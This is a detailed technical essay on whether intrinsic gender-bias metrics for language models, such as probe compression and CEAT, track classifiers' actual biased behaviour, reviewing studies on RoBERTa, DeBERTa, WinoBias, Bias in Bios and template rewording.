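A narrower focus on gender could still help when the text does match. Computing CEAT on biographies and comparing it with the same extrinsic scores would test this. Orgad and Belinkov list that combination as workable, but neither they nor Orgad and colleagues report it. If CEAT's R² rose to the level of compression's, the text would explain nearly all of the difference between the two metrics. If it stayed near zero, a useful measurement would need both matching text and a metric specific to gender.

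WinoBias can be useful for measuring some models. In the earlier study of coreference systems, compression on WinoBias sentences varied with the systems' behaviour on those same sentences, though mainly between two clusters of models. The occupation classifiers' behaviour, however, was measured on biographies.

### The matched values come from retrained classifiers

The biography column in the table is identical to the one Orgad and colleagues obtained after retraining the classification layer. Orgad and Belinkov call these the original correlations and do not mention retraining. The extrinsic scores behind these correlations therefore do not describe the debiased classifiers as they were before retraining.

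For the classifiers as first trained, R² values on biographies were lower for every metric except the sum of false positive rate gaps. The lower values included 0.202 for the sufficiency gap, 0.049 for the sum of true positive rate gaps, 0.150 for the sum of precision gaps and 0.001 for the correlation of false positive rate gaps. R² averaged 0.12 across the nine metrics before retraining and 0.27 after.

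The size of the effect depends considerably on whether the scores were taken before or after retraining. Orgad and Belinkov do not report how compression on WinoBias relates to the scores before retraining. If R² for the sufficiency gap were again 0.025, switching datasets would have lowered it by 0.18 before retraining, compared with 0.54 after. For the sum of true positive rate gaps, R² before retraining was already close to zero, so it could hardly have fallen.

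A good argument for still using the retrained scores is that once every classifier has a new layer trained on the same data, the remaining differences in behaviour come mostly from the representations, which compression is supposed to measure. But the retrained scores do not measure how a particular debiased classifier currently treats women and men.

The two papers also describe the strength of the relationship differently. Orgad and colleagues wrote that before retraining, some extrinsic metrics in occupation prediction had a "weak correlation" with compression and others had none. The later paper cites their study as finding that compression "correlates strongly" with various extrinsic metrics. This fairly describes the results for coreference, and for a few metrics in occupation prediction after retraining.

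Even after retraining, two of the nine matched R² values were close to zero: 0.046 for the sum of false positive rate gaps and 0.063 for the correlation of precision gaps. These two metrics provide hardly any evidence about the dataset swap, because R² could not have fallen much further. Orgad and colleagues suggest that gender information is only one part of the bias in the representations, and that compression misses other parts, such as a link between a particular name and a profession.

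### Forty classifiers in four groups

An R² is more convincing when it comes from many independent points. Orgad and colleagues trained ten new classification layers for each fine-tuned model, so their 400 retrained classifiers come from only forty fine-tuned language models and four kinds of training data. Classifiers in the same group resemble each other because they share a debiasing method, so they aren't independent tests of whether compression tracks bias.

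The fewer independent points there are, the higher R² must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With forty independent points, two unrelated quantities would reach an R² of about 0.10 only one time in twenty. With four points, that threshold rises to about 0.90. The right threshold here is somewhere in between, because random seeds produce real differences within a group. Seven of the nine biography values exceed 0.10, and none comes near 0.90. The papers give no confidence intervals for these R² values.

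Much of the relationship comes from differences between the group averages. After retraining, the four groups had the same order in their average sufficiency gaps and average sums of true positive rate gaps as in compression on biographies, with scrubbed models lowest and oversampled models highest. Four groups can be ranked in 24 ways, so any one metric has about a 4% probability of matching by chance. The matches are suggestive, but one or two among nine metrics are less surprising than they would be if only those metrics had been tested.

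The published averages and standard deviations also allow a rough estimate of how much the differences between the four groups contribute to R². If compression had no relationship with the sufficiency gap among classifiers trained on the same data, those differences alone would still produce an R² of about 0.35. The reported value is 0.567, so there was probably some relationship within the groups as well. For the sum of true positive rate gaps, the same calculation gives 0.27, against a reported 0.449. Both estimates assume that every retrained classifier counted as one point.

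The relationship on biographies is therefore probably real for these RoBERTa classifiers, though its exact strength is uncertain. The contrast with WinoBias is harder to attribute to chance in the choice of classifiers, because the same classifiers were measured on both datasets. But four groups are too few to show how general the contrast is. A fifth debiasing method could produce classifiers with unusually high or low compression for their level of bias, and one such group would be enough to change R² substantially.

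### What the probe on WinoBias measured

The description of the WinoBias measurement is short. Orgad and Belinkov say that they repeated the correlation tests with the metric measured on WinoBias, but they leave out several details that could affect the result:

- **The vector.** The paper does not specify whether the probe used the vector of the special marker at the start of the text, as on biographies, or that of the profession word, as in the coreference experiment.
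- **The gender labels.** The label could be the gender of the pronoun or the stereotypical gender of the profession.
- **The pronouns.** A probe that has to predict the gender of a visible "he" or "she" has a much easier job than one that has to guess from the word "nurse".
- **The order of the professions.** There is no mention of testing the probe only on unseen professions, the precaution against memorising in the coreference experiment.
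- **The number of runs.** The paper does not give the number of random seeds for the classifiers or the probes in this measurement.

The most natural guess is that they reused the procedure from the coreference experiment, with hidden pronouns, stereotypical labels and the vector of the profession word. If so, the swap changed which vector was measured as well as the sentences, because the classification layer of an occupation classifier receives only the vector of the start marker.

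Orgad and Belinkov plot compression on WinoBias against the sufficiency gap but give no averages or standard deviations for the four groups. Those figures would also help, because compression on WinoBias can be low. In the earlier study, Orgad and colleagues measured a compression of 10.12 for the pre-trained RoBERTa on biographies, but only 0.96, no better than the uniform code, on WinoBias with the coreference procedure. A copy of RoBERTa with random weights had 0.83. The values rose clearly above 1 only after fine-tuning on coreference.

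If the occupation classifiers also had values close to 1, the probe found almost no gender information on WinoBias, and most of the variation between classifiers was noise. R² would then be near zero regardless of how biased the classifiers were. CEAT had a similar problem on Reddit comments, where its values barely differed between the four groups.

Alternatively, the probe may have found plenty of gender information on WinoBias that was unrelated to how the classifiers treated women and men in biographies. Both possibilities are good reasons not to use WinoBias to judge an occupation classifier, but they have different implications for other datasets. If the problem was noise, another text from outside the task might work if the probe could extract gender from it more easily, whereas if the information was irrelevant, a more sensitive measurement on similar sentences would not help. The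 average compression of each group on WinoBias would do much to settle which explanation is right.

### DeBERTa

The relationship on matched text was already much weaker for DeBERTa, a different pre-trained model. Orgad and colleagues repeated the occupation experiment with it, again using biographies for compression and Reddit comments for CEAT. The table shows R² before and after retraining the classification layer.

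| Extrinsic metric | Compression on biographies | CEAT on Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gaps, correlation | 0.023 → 0.120 | 0.051 → 0.006 |
| True positive rate gaps, sum | 0.000 → 0.200 | 0.036 → 0.098 |
| False positive rate gaps, correlation | 0.083 → 0.153 | 0.121 → 0.149 |
| False positive rate gaps, sum | 0.055 → 0.013 | 0.009 → 0.021 |
| Precision gaps, correlation | 0.065 → 0.004 | 0.150 → 0.025 |
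| Precision gaps, sum | 0.083 → 0.118 | 0.027 → 0.068 |
| Independence gap | 0.034 → 0.084 | 0.000 → 0.054 |
| Separation gap | 0.000 → 0.117 | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Sufficiency gap | 0.016 → 0.250 | 0.046 → 0.042 |

Orgad and colleagues emphasise that the pattern resembles the one for RoBERTa. After retraining, R² for compression rose for seven of the nine metrics, and the sufficiency gap again had the highest value. But that value was only 0.250, less than half of RoBERTa's 0.567, and the average after retraining was 0.12.

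Before retraining, CEAT had a higher R² than compression for six of the nine metrics, even though CEAT used unrelated text. All of these values are small, so the ranking may not mean much, but it does show that computing an intrinsic metric on task data doesn't guarantee a useful result. After retraining, compression had the higher R² for seven metrics, one of them by only 0.004.

Orgad and Belinkov report the swap to WinoBias only for the RoBERTa classifiers. For DeBERTa, R² could have fallen by at most 0.25 after retraining, and by less than 0.12 for five of the nine metrics. The large contrast between the two datasets therefore rests on one pre-trained model, RoBERTa-base, which has about 120 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

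### Later studies

No published study appears to have repeated the swap on newer models. The closest follow-up concerns retrievers, which rank documents by how well each document's vector matches the vector for a search query. In *MultiContrievers* (2024), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues trained 25 retrievers from 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. Goldfarb-Tarrant also co-wrote the 2022 debiasing study.

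They measured gender compression on Bias in Bios, then repeated their experiments on Wikipedia pages about people to check that the results did not depend on one dataset. This is a much smaller change than the one from biographies to WinoBias, because both datasets describe real people and label each person's gender. However, 85% of the people in the Wikipedia data are men, compared with 55% in Bias in Bios. They measured biased behaviour on a third dataset, made up of questions that people had typed into Google, by comparing how well the retrievers answered questions about women and about men.

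Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed gender from the representations to see how this gap changed, rather than correlating it with compression. They used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the directions in the vectors that the classifier relies on, and repeats. Compression fell to 1.4, close to the value for no extractable gender. Performance dropped by about 5 points on questions about women and men but did not change on questions that did not involve gender, so the retrievers had evidently been using gender information to find the right documents. The drop was equal for women and men, so the gap between them stayed the same.

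Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected the gap to shrink, as biased behaviour did in the 2022 study when gender became harder to extract. They suggest the cause lies in the documents or the questions. For example, articles about women may be less informative, and then no change to the representations would close the gap. They state in a footnote that they replicated the 2022 study with their own removal method in place of scrubbing, "showing equivalence", but they give no figures. The replication supports the earlier findings about debiasing and gender extraction on matched text, but it does not test the comparison with WinoBias.

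Other recent studies cover different parts of the question. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured compression in several more models, but only on biographies, and they did not calculate how closely compression tracked the behaviour of individual classifiers. They left decoder models, which generate text and power chatbots, to future research. An and colleagues studied large language models, but they used a different intrinsic measure and did not test whether measuring on another dataset would have made it a more reliable sign of bias.

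## Why does the same model give different readings on different text?

The same pre-trained RoBERTa had a gender compression of 10.12 on biographies but only 0.96 on WinoBias sentences. The table also gives Orgad and colleagues' measurements for a copy with random weights and for the models they fine-tuned without debiasing. The fine-tuned models were trained on occupation prediction in the first column and on coreference in the second.

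| RoBERTa | Compression on biographies | Compression on WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 5.61 | 0.83 |
| Pre-trained | 10.12 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 4.12 | 1.98 |

Even the random network has higher compression on biographies than any of the three models has on WinoBias, so much of the reading depends on the text and on what the probe has to predict.

### Values below 1

A compression of 0.83 means that the gender labels took about 1.2 bits each to encode, more than the 1 bit of the uniform code, because the probe was too often confident and wrong.

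Suppose a probe always gives one gender a probability of 0.9 and is right 60% of the time. A right answer takes 0.15 bits to encode and a wrong one 3.32, which averages 1.42 bits per label and gives a compression of 0.70, even though the probe is right more often than a coin toss. A reading just under 1 therefore shows only that the probe found no pattern reliable enough to save bits, and the vectors may still contain gender information.

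The WinoBias procedure makes such mistakes likely because each new block tests the probe on professions it wasn't trained on. If the 40 professions take up equal shares of the data, the first probe trains on about one profession, and the probe that encodes the last third of the labels trains on 27. A linear probe with 768 weights can usually fit the labels of 27 different words perfectly, even if the words have nothing in common. It can then assign high probability to wrong labels for the other 13.

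### Why random weights still reveal gender

In a network with random weights, every word starts as a random vector, but "she" gets the same one each time. The layers then mix the vectors of all the words in the text, so each word affects the start marker's final vector. In biographies that contain "she", that vector shifts in roughly the same direction, which a linear probe can learn from examples.

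On biographies, a network with random weights is enough to produce most of the reading. Encoding 1,000 labels takes 1,000 bits with the uniform code, about 178 with the probe on the random network, and about 99 with the probe on the pre-trained network. The random network therefore saves about 822 of the 901 bits that the pre-trained one saves. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) saw something similar with BERT in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* Their probe, a small neural network, scored 95.7 (F1) on a coreference test with the pre-trained model and 89.6 with a random copy.

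On WinoBias, Orgad and colleagues masked the pronouns, so the probe had to rely on the profession word. In a random network, the vector for "nurse" is no closer to "secretary" than to "carpenter", so what the probe learns about one profession doesn't help it with another.

The fine-tuned occupation classifier scores 4.12, lower than even the random network. As it learned to sort biographies by occupation, its start marker lost some of the detail that random mixing preserves. So compression on biographies partly measures how well a vector preserves the words of the text, which is different from prejudice about jobs.

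### How the two measurements differ

Orgad and colleagues set up the probe differently for the two tasks in four respects.

| | Biographies | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | start marker, for the whole text | profession word |
| Label | gender of the person | stereotypical gender of the profession |
| Pronouns | visible | masked |
| Variety | tens of thousands of people | 40 professions |

The gender labels in Bias in Bios come from the pronouns, so a biography with its pronouns in place contains the label a probe has to predict. WinoBias labels physicians as stereotypically male, but none of its sentences state this. If a probe can predict this label for a profession that wasn't in its training data, the model must have learned during its own training to represent male-dominated professions similarly.

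Occupation gives no clue to gender in the balanced test biographies, but it is nearly the only clue on WinoBias, where the pronouns are masked. A model that preserves pronouns well but has no job stereotypes would have a high compression on the biographies and a compression of about 1 on WinoBias. A model that has strong stereotypes but preserves pronouns poorly would show the reverse. In both cases, the readings would differ without contradicting each other because they measure different properties.

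The choice of vector affects how easily the probe can memorise. The vector of a profession word mostly reflects that word, so a probe can learn the professions one by one. The start marker's vector summarises up to 128 tokens, and no single word dominates it. The number of examples also matters, since the first block of biographies, at 2% of the data, already covers several hundred people.

Nobody has varied these four features one at a time for the same model, so we don't know how much each contributes to the difference between 10.12 and 0.96. Masking the pronouns in the biographies would be the simplest first step.

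### A formula for the share of texts that reveal gender

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, derived how well any probe can do when only some of the texts reveal gender through pronouns or other markers. They score probes by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen text labelled "woman" gets a higher "woman" score from the probe than a randomly chosen text labelled "man". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

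Their formula has two inputs. The first, α, is the fraction of texts that contain a gender marker such as "woman" or "he". The second, s, is the distance between the average vector of the texts marked as female and that of the texts marked as male, in units of the spread within each group. The highest possible AUC is

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

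Each term covers one kind of pair:

- With probability α², both texts have a marker. Their average scores are s apart, and the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2).
- With probability 2α(1−α), only one has a marker. The unmarked text lies halfway between the groups on average, so the distance is s/2.
- With probability (1−α)², neither has a marker, and the ranking is a coin toss.

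For s = 8, both values of Φ are almost exactly 1. If all texts have a marker, the best AUC is 1.00. At α = 0.3 it is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.75, and at α = 0.1 it is 0.59. The table also includes a much smaller separation, s = 2, for comparison.

| Share of marked texts | Highest AUC, s = 8 | Highest AUC, s = 2 | Highest compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 8.5 |
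| 30% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The last column applies the same reasoning to compression and is not part of Hai and Li's theory. If the unmarked texts hold no clue to their labels, encoding each of those labels takes at least one bit on average. Even if the labels of marked texts take no bits after the first 2% of the data, the overall average is at least 0.02 + 0.98(1−α) bits per label. Raising the share of marked texts from 80% to 92% more than doubles the highest possible compression, from 4.6 to 10.2, without any change to the model. By this calculation, at least 92% of the biographies must have revealed the person's gender for RoBERTa to reach 10.12.

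Hai and Li assume that the vectors in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, that unmarked texts lie midway between the two marked groups, and that whether a text has a marker doesn't depend on its label. They also assume that an unmarked text contains no information about its label. If these assumptions hold, no classifier can beat the formula, so a more powerful probe wouldn't help.

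### The test on six models

Hai and Li tested the formula on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT, and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. For gender, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker such as "man" or "woman", plus unmarked versions that used words such as "person". They estimated s once for each model from the marked sentences, then predicted the AUC for nine mixtures of 300 sentences. They did the same for race, religion and age.

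With markers in every sentence, the AUC was 1.000 for all six models and four attributes, even though s ranged from 8 to 40. With markers in 30% of the sentences, the AUC for gender fell to between 0.67 and 0.72. The formula gave a maximum of 0.75, which a probe trained on only 300 sentences would not quite reach. The average error across the nine mixtures was typically 0.015, and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT.

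This is good evidence about α but weak evidence about s. When s is 8 or more, the formula gives nearly the same curve for every model, so differences between models could hardly have made the test fail. Hai and Li also labelled the unmarked sentences at random, so those sentences can't contain any information about their labels. The results mainly confirm that adding random labels lowers a probe's score by the expected amount.

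Hai and Li showed in another experiment that real text without markers is less neutral. They applied the probe that had learned to separate "man" from "woman" to unmarked sentences about 16 professions that also appear in WinoBias. It separated male-dominated from female-dominated professions with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. When they made the labels of unmarked sentences follow the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC stayed at 0.64 to 0.69 even with very few markers, instead of dropping towards 0.5.

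Hai and Li also trained probes directly on the unmarked profession sentences and got an AUC of 1.000 in every model. However, they kept only combinations of profession and sentence frame apart between training and testing. The same profession could appear in both, so the probe could memorise it. Orgad and colleagues had prevented this in their WinoBias test, where the label was also a stereotype and RoBERTa's score of 0.96 seems to show the opposite. The two studies also used different models and scores, but the contrast illustrates how much a reading for stereotypes can depend on whether the professions in the test are new.

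Hai and Li use the formula to calculate that a probe with 300 sentences needs markers in at least 5% or 6% of them before its score can be distinguished from chance, however far apart the two groups are. A null result on text with fewer markers could therefore mean either that the model is unbiased or that the text provided too little evidence to detect bias.

### How fine-tuning affects some texts more than others

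Markers and labels can explain why readings are higher on one text than another, but they do not by themselves explain why compression stopped correlating with the classifiers' behaviour in the dataset swap. If each occupation classifier's compression on WinoBias were a fifth of its compression on biographies, R² would be the same for both. So changing the text must also have changed which classifiers scored high. Noise could cause this, as could fine-tuning if it changes a model's representations of task text more than those of other text.

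The basic reason is visible in a single layer that multiplies an input vector by a table of weights. During fine-tuning, each training example changes the weights in proportion to its own input vector. If all the training inputs point along the first of two axes, training changes only the weights for that axis. A new input along the first axis then gets the full effect, an input of (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of it, and an input along the second axis gets none. *Transliterated Zero-Shot Domain Adaptation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) describes the last case, in which fine-tuning changes neither the representation nor the prediction for unrelated speech.

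Ordinary English texts are never that unrelated. A biography and a WinoBias sentence share grammar and many words, and in a deep network a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next. So we would expect some effect on WinoBias, but a weaker one.

Merchant and colleagues tested this on BERT. They fine-tuned it to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to answer questions about a passage. For 5,000 words sampled from a text, they computed the cosine between every pair of vectors in both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models, then correlated the two sets of cosines. A correlation of 1 means words that were close before fine-tuning are just as close afterwards.

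For both tasks, the correlation was clearly lower on task text than on random Wikipedia sentences, so fine-tuning had changed the model's representations of task text more. Most of the change was in the top layers, which supply the vectors for classification. Whether the task text came from the training set or was new to the model made little difference. The result also held when Merchant and colleagues used single sentences or questions instead of pairs, so the paired format doesn't explain it.

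However, the passages in the question-answering task come from Wikipedia too. Text can therefore be unfamiliar to a fine-tuned model because of its form, even if it has the same source and subject as the text used for fine-tuning. This suggests that an occupation classifier may give different readings on sentences about jobs than on biographies.

Wikipedia was also part of BERT's pre-training data, so the comparison may not carry over to artificial sentences like those in WinoBias. Merchant and colleagues measured the overall arrangement of the vectors, not gender. When they probed for grammatical properties, fine-tuning usually changed the scores by only a point or two. The clearest gains came when the property was close to the task. For example, a model fine-tuned to parse sentences improved by 4 points on a test of phrase structure.

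Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found on five tasks that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels apart while largely preserving the original layout. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) describes the same effect as a single cluster of task text splitting into one cluster per class.

In an occupation classifier, the representations of nurses' biographies would move away from those of surgeons' biographies. Most of the nurses in the training data are women and most of the surgeons are men, so the model can use gendered words to help separate them. How much it uses those words depends on the training data, which the debiasing methods modify. Differences between debiased classifiers should therefore be easiest to find in biographies. This conclusion is an inference, because none of these three studies measured gender.

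### Where a classifier's bias comes from

If a classifier's bias came mostly from pre-training, it wouldn't matter much that fine-tuning affects the model less on other texts. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether it does, using RoBERTa on biographies without pronouns and on toxic comment detection. Before fine-tuning, they altered the model by adding noise, applying a debiasing method or replacing all its weights with random ones, then checked whether the fine-tuned classifier's bias changed.

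Pre-training barely affected the gender gaps in occupation classification. These gaps were the differences between the true positive rates for women and men in each of 28 occupations. The pattern of gaps in a classifier with no pre-training correlated at 0.93 with the pattern in the ordinary pre-trained one. Even after strong debiasing of the pre-trained model, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

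Steed and colleagues also fitted a regression to find what predicts the gaps. One predictor was the pre-trained model's preference for "she" or "he" in templates such as "___ is a nurse". This is an extrinsic metric by Orgad and Belinkov's definition. The preference alone accounted for 3% of the variation. Adding the percentage of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data raised that to 50%.

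This supports measuring on task data, since a metric computed on text where fine-tuning barely changes the model's behaviour would miss the main source of bias. But another result in the same study complicates the argument. When Steed and colleagues repeated the template test after fine-tuning, the model's preference for "she" or "he" now also followed the percentage of women in the biographies, and the preference before fine-tuning no longer had a detectable effect. So training on biographies had changed the model's behaviour on other kinds of text.

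The templates name the same occupations, which may have helped the effect spread. For toxic comments, the same analysis accounted for only 2% of the variation, and the small effect of the fine-tuning data went in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning can evidently affect other texts, at least when they are about the same subject. A compression of pure noise on WinoBias would therefore need another explanation, such as the small number of professions.

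Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments with BERT and also found that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the pre-trained model. Like Steed and colleagues, they found that balancing the number of women and men in each occupation hardly helped. Deleting the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's representations reduced bias in every occupation. By contrast, Orgad and colleagues had found that balancing by subsampling helped more than scrubbing. One possible reason is that the other two studies removed the pronouns, the most obvious clue to gender, before balancing the data.

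Pre-training can still matter. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a language model with a debiasing method, then gave it a new classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model again without debiasing. Some of the reduction in bias carried over to the second task. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results because the debiasing in that experiment also took place during fine-tuning.

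The amount of fine-tuning data may determine whether a model's bias comes mainly from pre-training or from the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) studied this in image classifiers in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pre-trained one network to tell women from men in photographs and others on less gendered tasks, then fine-tuned each to recognise features such as earrings. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gendered network was more biased for 4 of 11 features. The difference disappeared after about 512 images for earrings, but only after about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to recognise and more strongly associated with gender in the data. Bias in Bios has hundreds of thousands of examples, so if text classifiers behave similarly, its imbalances should mostly override bias from pre-training.

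Without fine-tuning, no task data can override a model's earlier bias. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) tested four chat models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. It measured which of two WinoBias professions each model preferred as a continuation of the text, and which it chose when asked whom the pronoun referred to. The biases in these two measurements correlated at 0.94 or more across professions. Both are biases in predictions, not representations, but they show that bias can persist when only the prompt changes.

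The choice of text still affected the size of the bias in these models. For each profession, Sivakumar and colleagues measured the absolute difference between how often a model chose it when the pronoun was "he" and how often when it was "she", then averaged the differences over all professions. For Llama 3 8B with a few examples in the prompt, the average was 46 percentage points on sentences where only knowledge of the world could settle who the pronoun referred to, and 6 points on sentences where the grammar settled it.

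## How far do templates, wording and the mix of examples move a bias score?

Biographies and WinoBias sentences differ in many ways, so it is unsurprising if they give different bias scores. But scores also change, sometimes a great deal, between datasets of the same kind, such as two near-identical templates or two samples of the same biographies. Orgad and Belinkov's swap used one dataset of each kind. If a different set of coreference sentences could have given a different score, their comparison can't fully separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of those particular sentences.

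### Templates meant to carry no meaning

If SEAT's templates carry as little meaning as May and colleagues intended, the choice of template shouldn't matter. Delobelle and colleagues tested this on BERT with eleven templates. Eight came from SEAT, including "This is the ___" and "The ___ is here", and one, which ended in a masked word, came from a different bias test. The other two were controls with obvious content, such as "The ___ is an engineer".

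Delobelle and colleagues used SEAT, an intrinsic bias metric, to score 20 random sets of professions with every template. Each set had ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male professions. They expected some sets to show more bias than others, so the scores from two templates that measure the same thing should correlate strongly across the 20 sets. With 20 pairs of scores, a correlation must be about 0.44 or higher to be unlikely to arise by chance.

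When they used the vector of the start marker to represent the whole sentence, as SEAT does for BERT, only 17 of the 55 pairs of templates had a positive correlation above that threshold. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but their scores correlated at −0.07. The correlation was −0.48 between "The ___ is a person" and "It is the ___", so sets of professions that looked more biased with one template tended to look less biased with the other.

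The results were steadier with the vector of the inserted word. The number of pairs with a clear positive correlation doubled to 34, and none had a clear negative one. In a separate comparison, four methods that use the word's own vector had correlations of 0.69 to 0.90 with each other, but only 0.45 to 0.59 with a method that uses the start marker's vector in a template. The WinoBias swap may have involved the same change of vector, which alone could have altered the scores.

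Delobelle and colleagues also measured how much meaning the templates carry. They had BERT predict a word in each template and compared its probabilities with those for "This is the ___". Templates without any meaning should all give the same probabilities. The distance between two sets of probabilities is their relative entropy,

D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) ÷ q(w)),

where p(w) is the probability of word w in the template being tested and q(w) its probability in "This is the ___". Suppose "he" and "she" are the only options, with probabilities of 60% and 40% in "This is the ___". A template that changes them to 75% and 25% has a distance of 0.05, and one that changes them to 90% and 10% has a distance of 0.23.

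| Template | Distance, all words | Distance, gendered words only |
|---|---|---|
| "That is the ___" | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| "There is the ___" | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| "The ___ is there" | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| "The ___ is a person" | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| "The ___ is a", then a masked word | 2.57 | 0.83 |
| "The ___ is an engineer" (control) | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| "The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills" (control) | 5.02 | 0.72 |

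The SEAT templates are clearly more neutral than the controls, but a small distance from the reference did not guarantee similar bias scores. "There is the ___" is only 0.06 away from the reference on gendered words, yet its bias scores measured with the start marker's vector had no clear correlation with those of eight of the other ten templates.

This experiment varied the professions and used a single model, so it doesn't show that the templates would rank different models differently. Correlations reached 0.97 with the inserted word's vector, so the weak correlations are unlikely to be mainly due to the random sets hardly differing in how biased they were.

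### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, asked the same question about extrinsic metrics. They took templates from four published bias tests and reworded them by changing the tense, switching between active and passive, or substituting synonyms. They kept the new versions that a majority of a small group of language-processing experts approved. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for three of the tasks and used the pre-trained model for the fourth, which was predicting masked words.

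For some of the measures, the table gives the score on the original templates and the average score on the reworded ones. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer is always "neutral".

| Task and measure | Original | Reworded | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: gender difference in the probability of "neutral" | −0.037 | 0.007 | −81% |
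| Toxic comments: false positive rate differences, summed over identity groups | 7.69 | 5.78 | −25% |
| Toxic comments: false negative rate differences, summed over identity groups | 1.22 | 2.77 | +127% |
| Masked words: positive traits that lean male | 21.7% | 52.5% | +141% |
| Masked words: negative traits that lean male | 21.1% | 55.3% | +162% |

The extremes of −81% and +162% come from different tasks with different measures, so they are not the range of a single score. The percentages also ignore whether a difference is positive or negative. In the inference task, the average difference both shrank and changed direction.

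The masked-word test had only one original template, of the form "[person] is [trait]", and four reworded versions. Changing "is" to "was" raised the share of traits that lean male to 67% for positive traits and 71% for negative ones. Changing it to "can be described as" lowered the shares to 6% and 3%. The shares for positive and negative traits moved together both times, which suggests the rewording mainly changed the model's overall preference for male or female words, rather than its associations with particular traits. The metric's correction for such a preference evidently didn't remove it.

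The results for sentiment were more stable. For each template, Seshadri and colleagues tested whether the model gave significantly higher positive scores to sentences about men, to sentences about women, or to neither. Of 40 reworded templates, 27 stayed in the same category as the original, nine lost a significant difference in favour of men, three gained one, and one reversed direction. A small shift in the scores can be enough to cross the significance threshold, so these counts can exaggerate the effect of rewording. The direction of the bias was therefore fairly robust to rewording, though a test using a single template could easily miss the bias.

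### Rebuilt benchmarks and model rankings

A bias score that depends on wording could still help choose between models if rewording affected them all equally. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) tested this by rebuilding two benchmarks that use extrinsic metrics and measuring several models on each version.

Winogender is a coreference test similar to WinoBias, with sentences such as "The broker called the client because he had requested a phone consultation." A system's score is the percentage of sentences in which it picks a different person when "she" replaces "he". Selvam and colleagues added clauses such as "who just returned from the beach" to these sentences, inserted adjectives, or replaced words with synonyms. None of these changes should affect who the pronoun refers to.

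The table gives the percentage of changed answers for five systems. Higher scores mean more measured bias.

| Version of Winogender | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | Longformer | UnifiedQA large | UnifiedQA base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.83 | 5.83 | 9.16 | 15.41 | 16.66 |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.50 | 5.50 | 10.08 | 23.50 | 14.75 |
| Clause after the other person | 10.33 | 8.00 | 8.83 | 15.75 | 15.00 |
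| Adjective before the occupation | 8.22 | 5.34 | 6.87 | 17.31 | 16.12 |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.92 | 5.37 | 9.75 | 25.45 | 15.57 |
| Adjective before the other person | 5.97 | 5.69 | 10.77 | 18.52 | 13.84 |
| Adjective after the other person | 8.48 | 7.49 | 11.69 | 18.17 | 15.91 |
| Synonyms | 7.92 | 7.50 | 12.08 | 15.83 | 17.92 |

SpanBERT ties for the lowest score on the original version but has only the third-lowest when a clause follows the other person. The large UnifiedQA model scores slightly below the base model on the original and ten points above it when an adjective follows the occupation. (The paper's text describes that version as lowering the large model's bias, but the table shows a rise.)

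SpanBERT, the small UnifiedQA model and Longformer score lower than the other two in every version. So Winogender could reliably separate systems whose scores were far apart, but not those within a few points of each other.

Part of the instability comes from what the metric counts. A system that always picks the first person mentioned would score 0, and one that guesses at random would score about 50, though neither associates gender with occupations. Selvam and colleagues point out that a system may also use shortcuts such as linking "she" to the nearest person. Adding a clause changes the distances between words, so it can change the score without any change in gender bias.

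The other benchmark, BiasNLI, pairs sentences such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". Since the first doesn't specify the doctor's gender, a system should answer "neutral", and a higher share of neutral answers means less bias. On the original sentences, a system built on ELMo gave 41.6% neutral answers and RoBERTa-base gave 15.3%. When Selvam and colleagues negated the verbs ("did not buy"), the ELMo system dropped to 13.4% and RoBERTa-base rose to 20.0%, which reversed their order. Some systems may handle negation badly, and the metric doesn't distinguish this from gender bias because it doesn't compare answers about men with answers about women.

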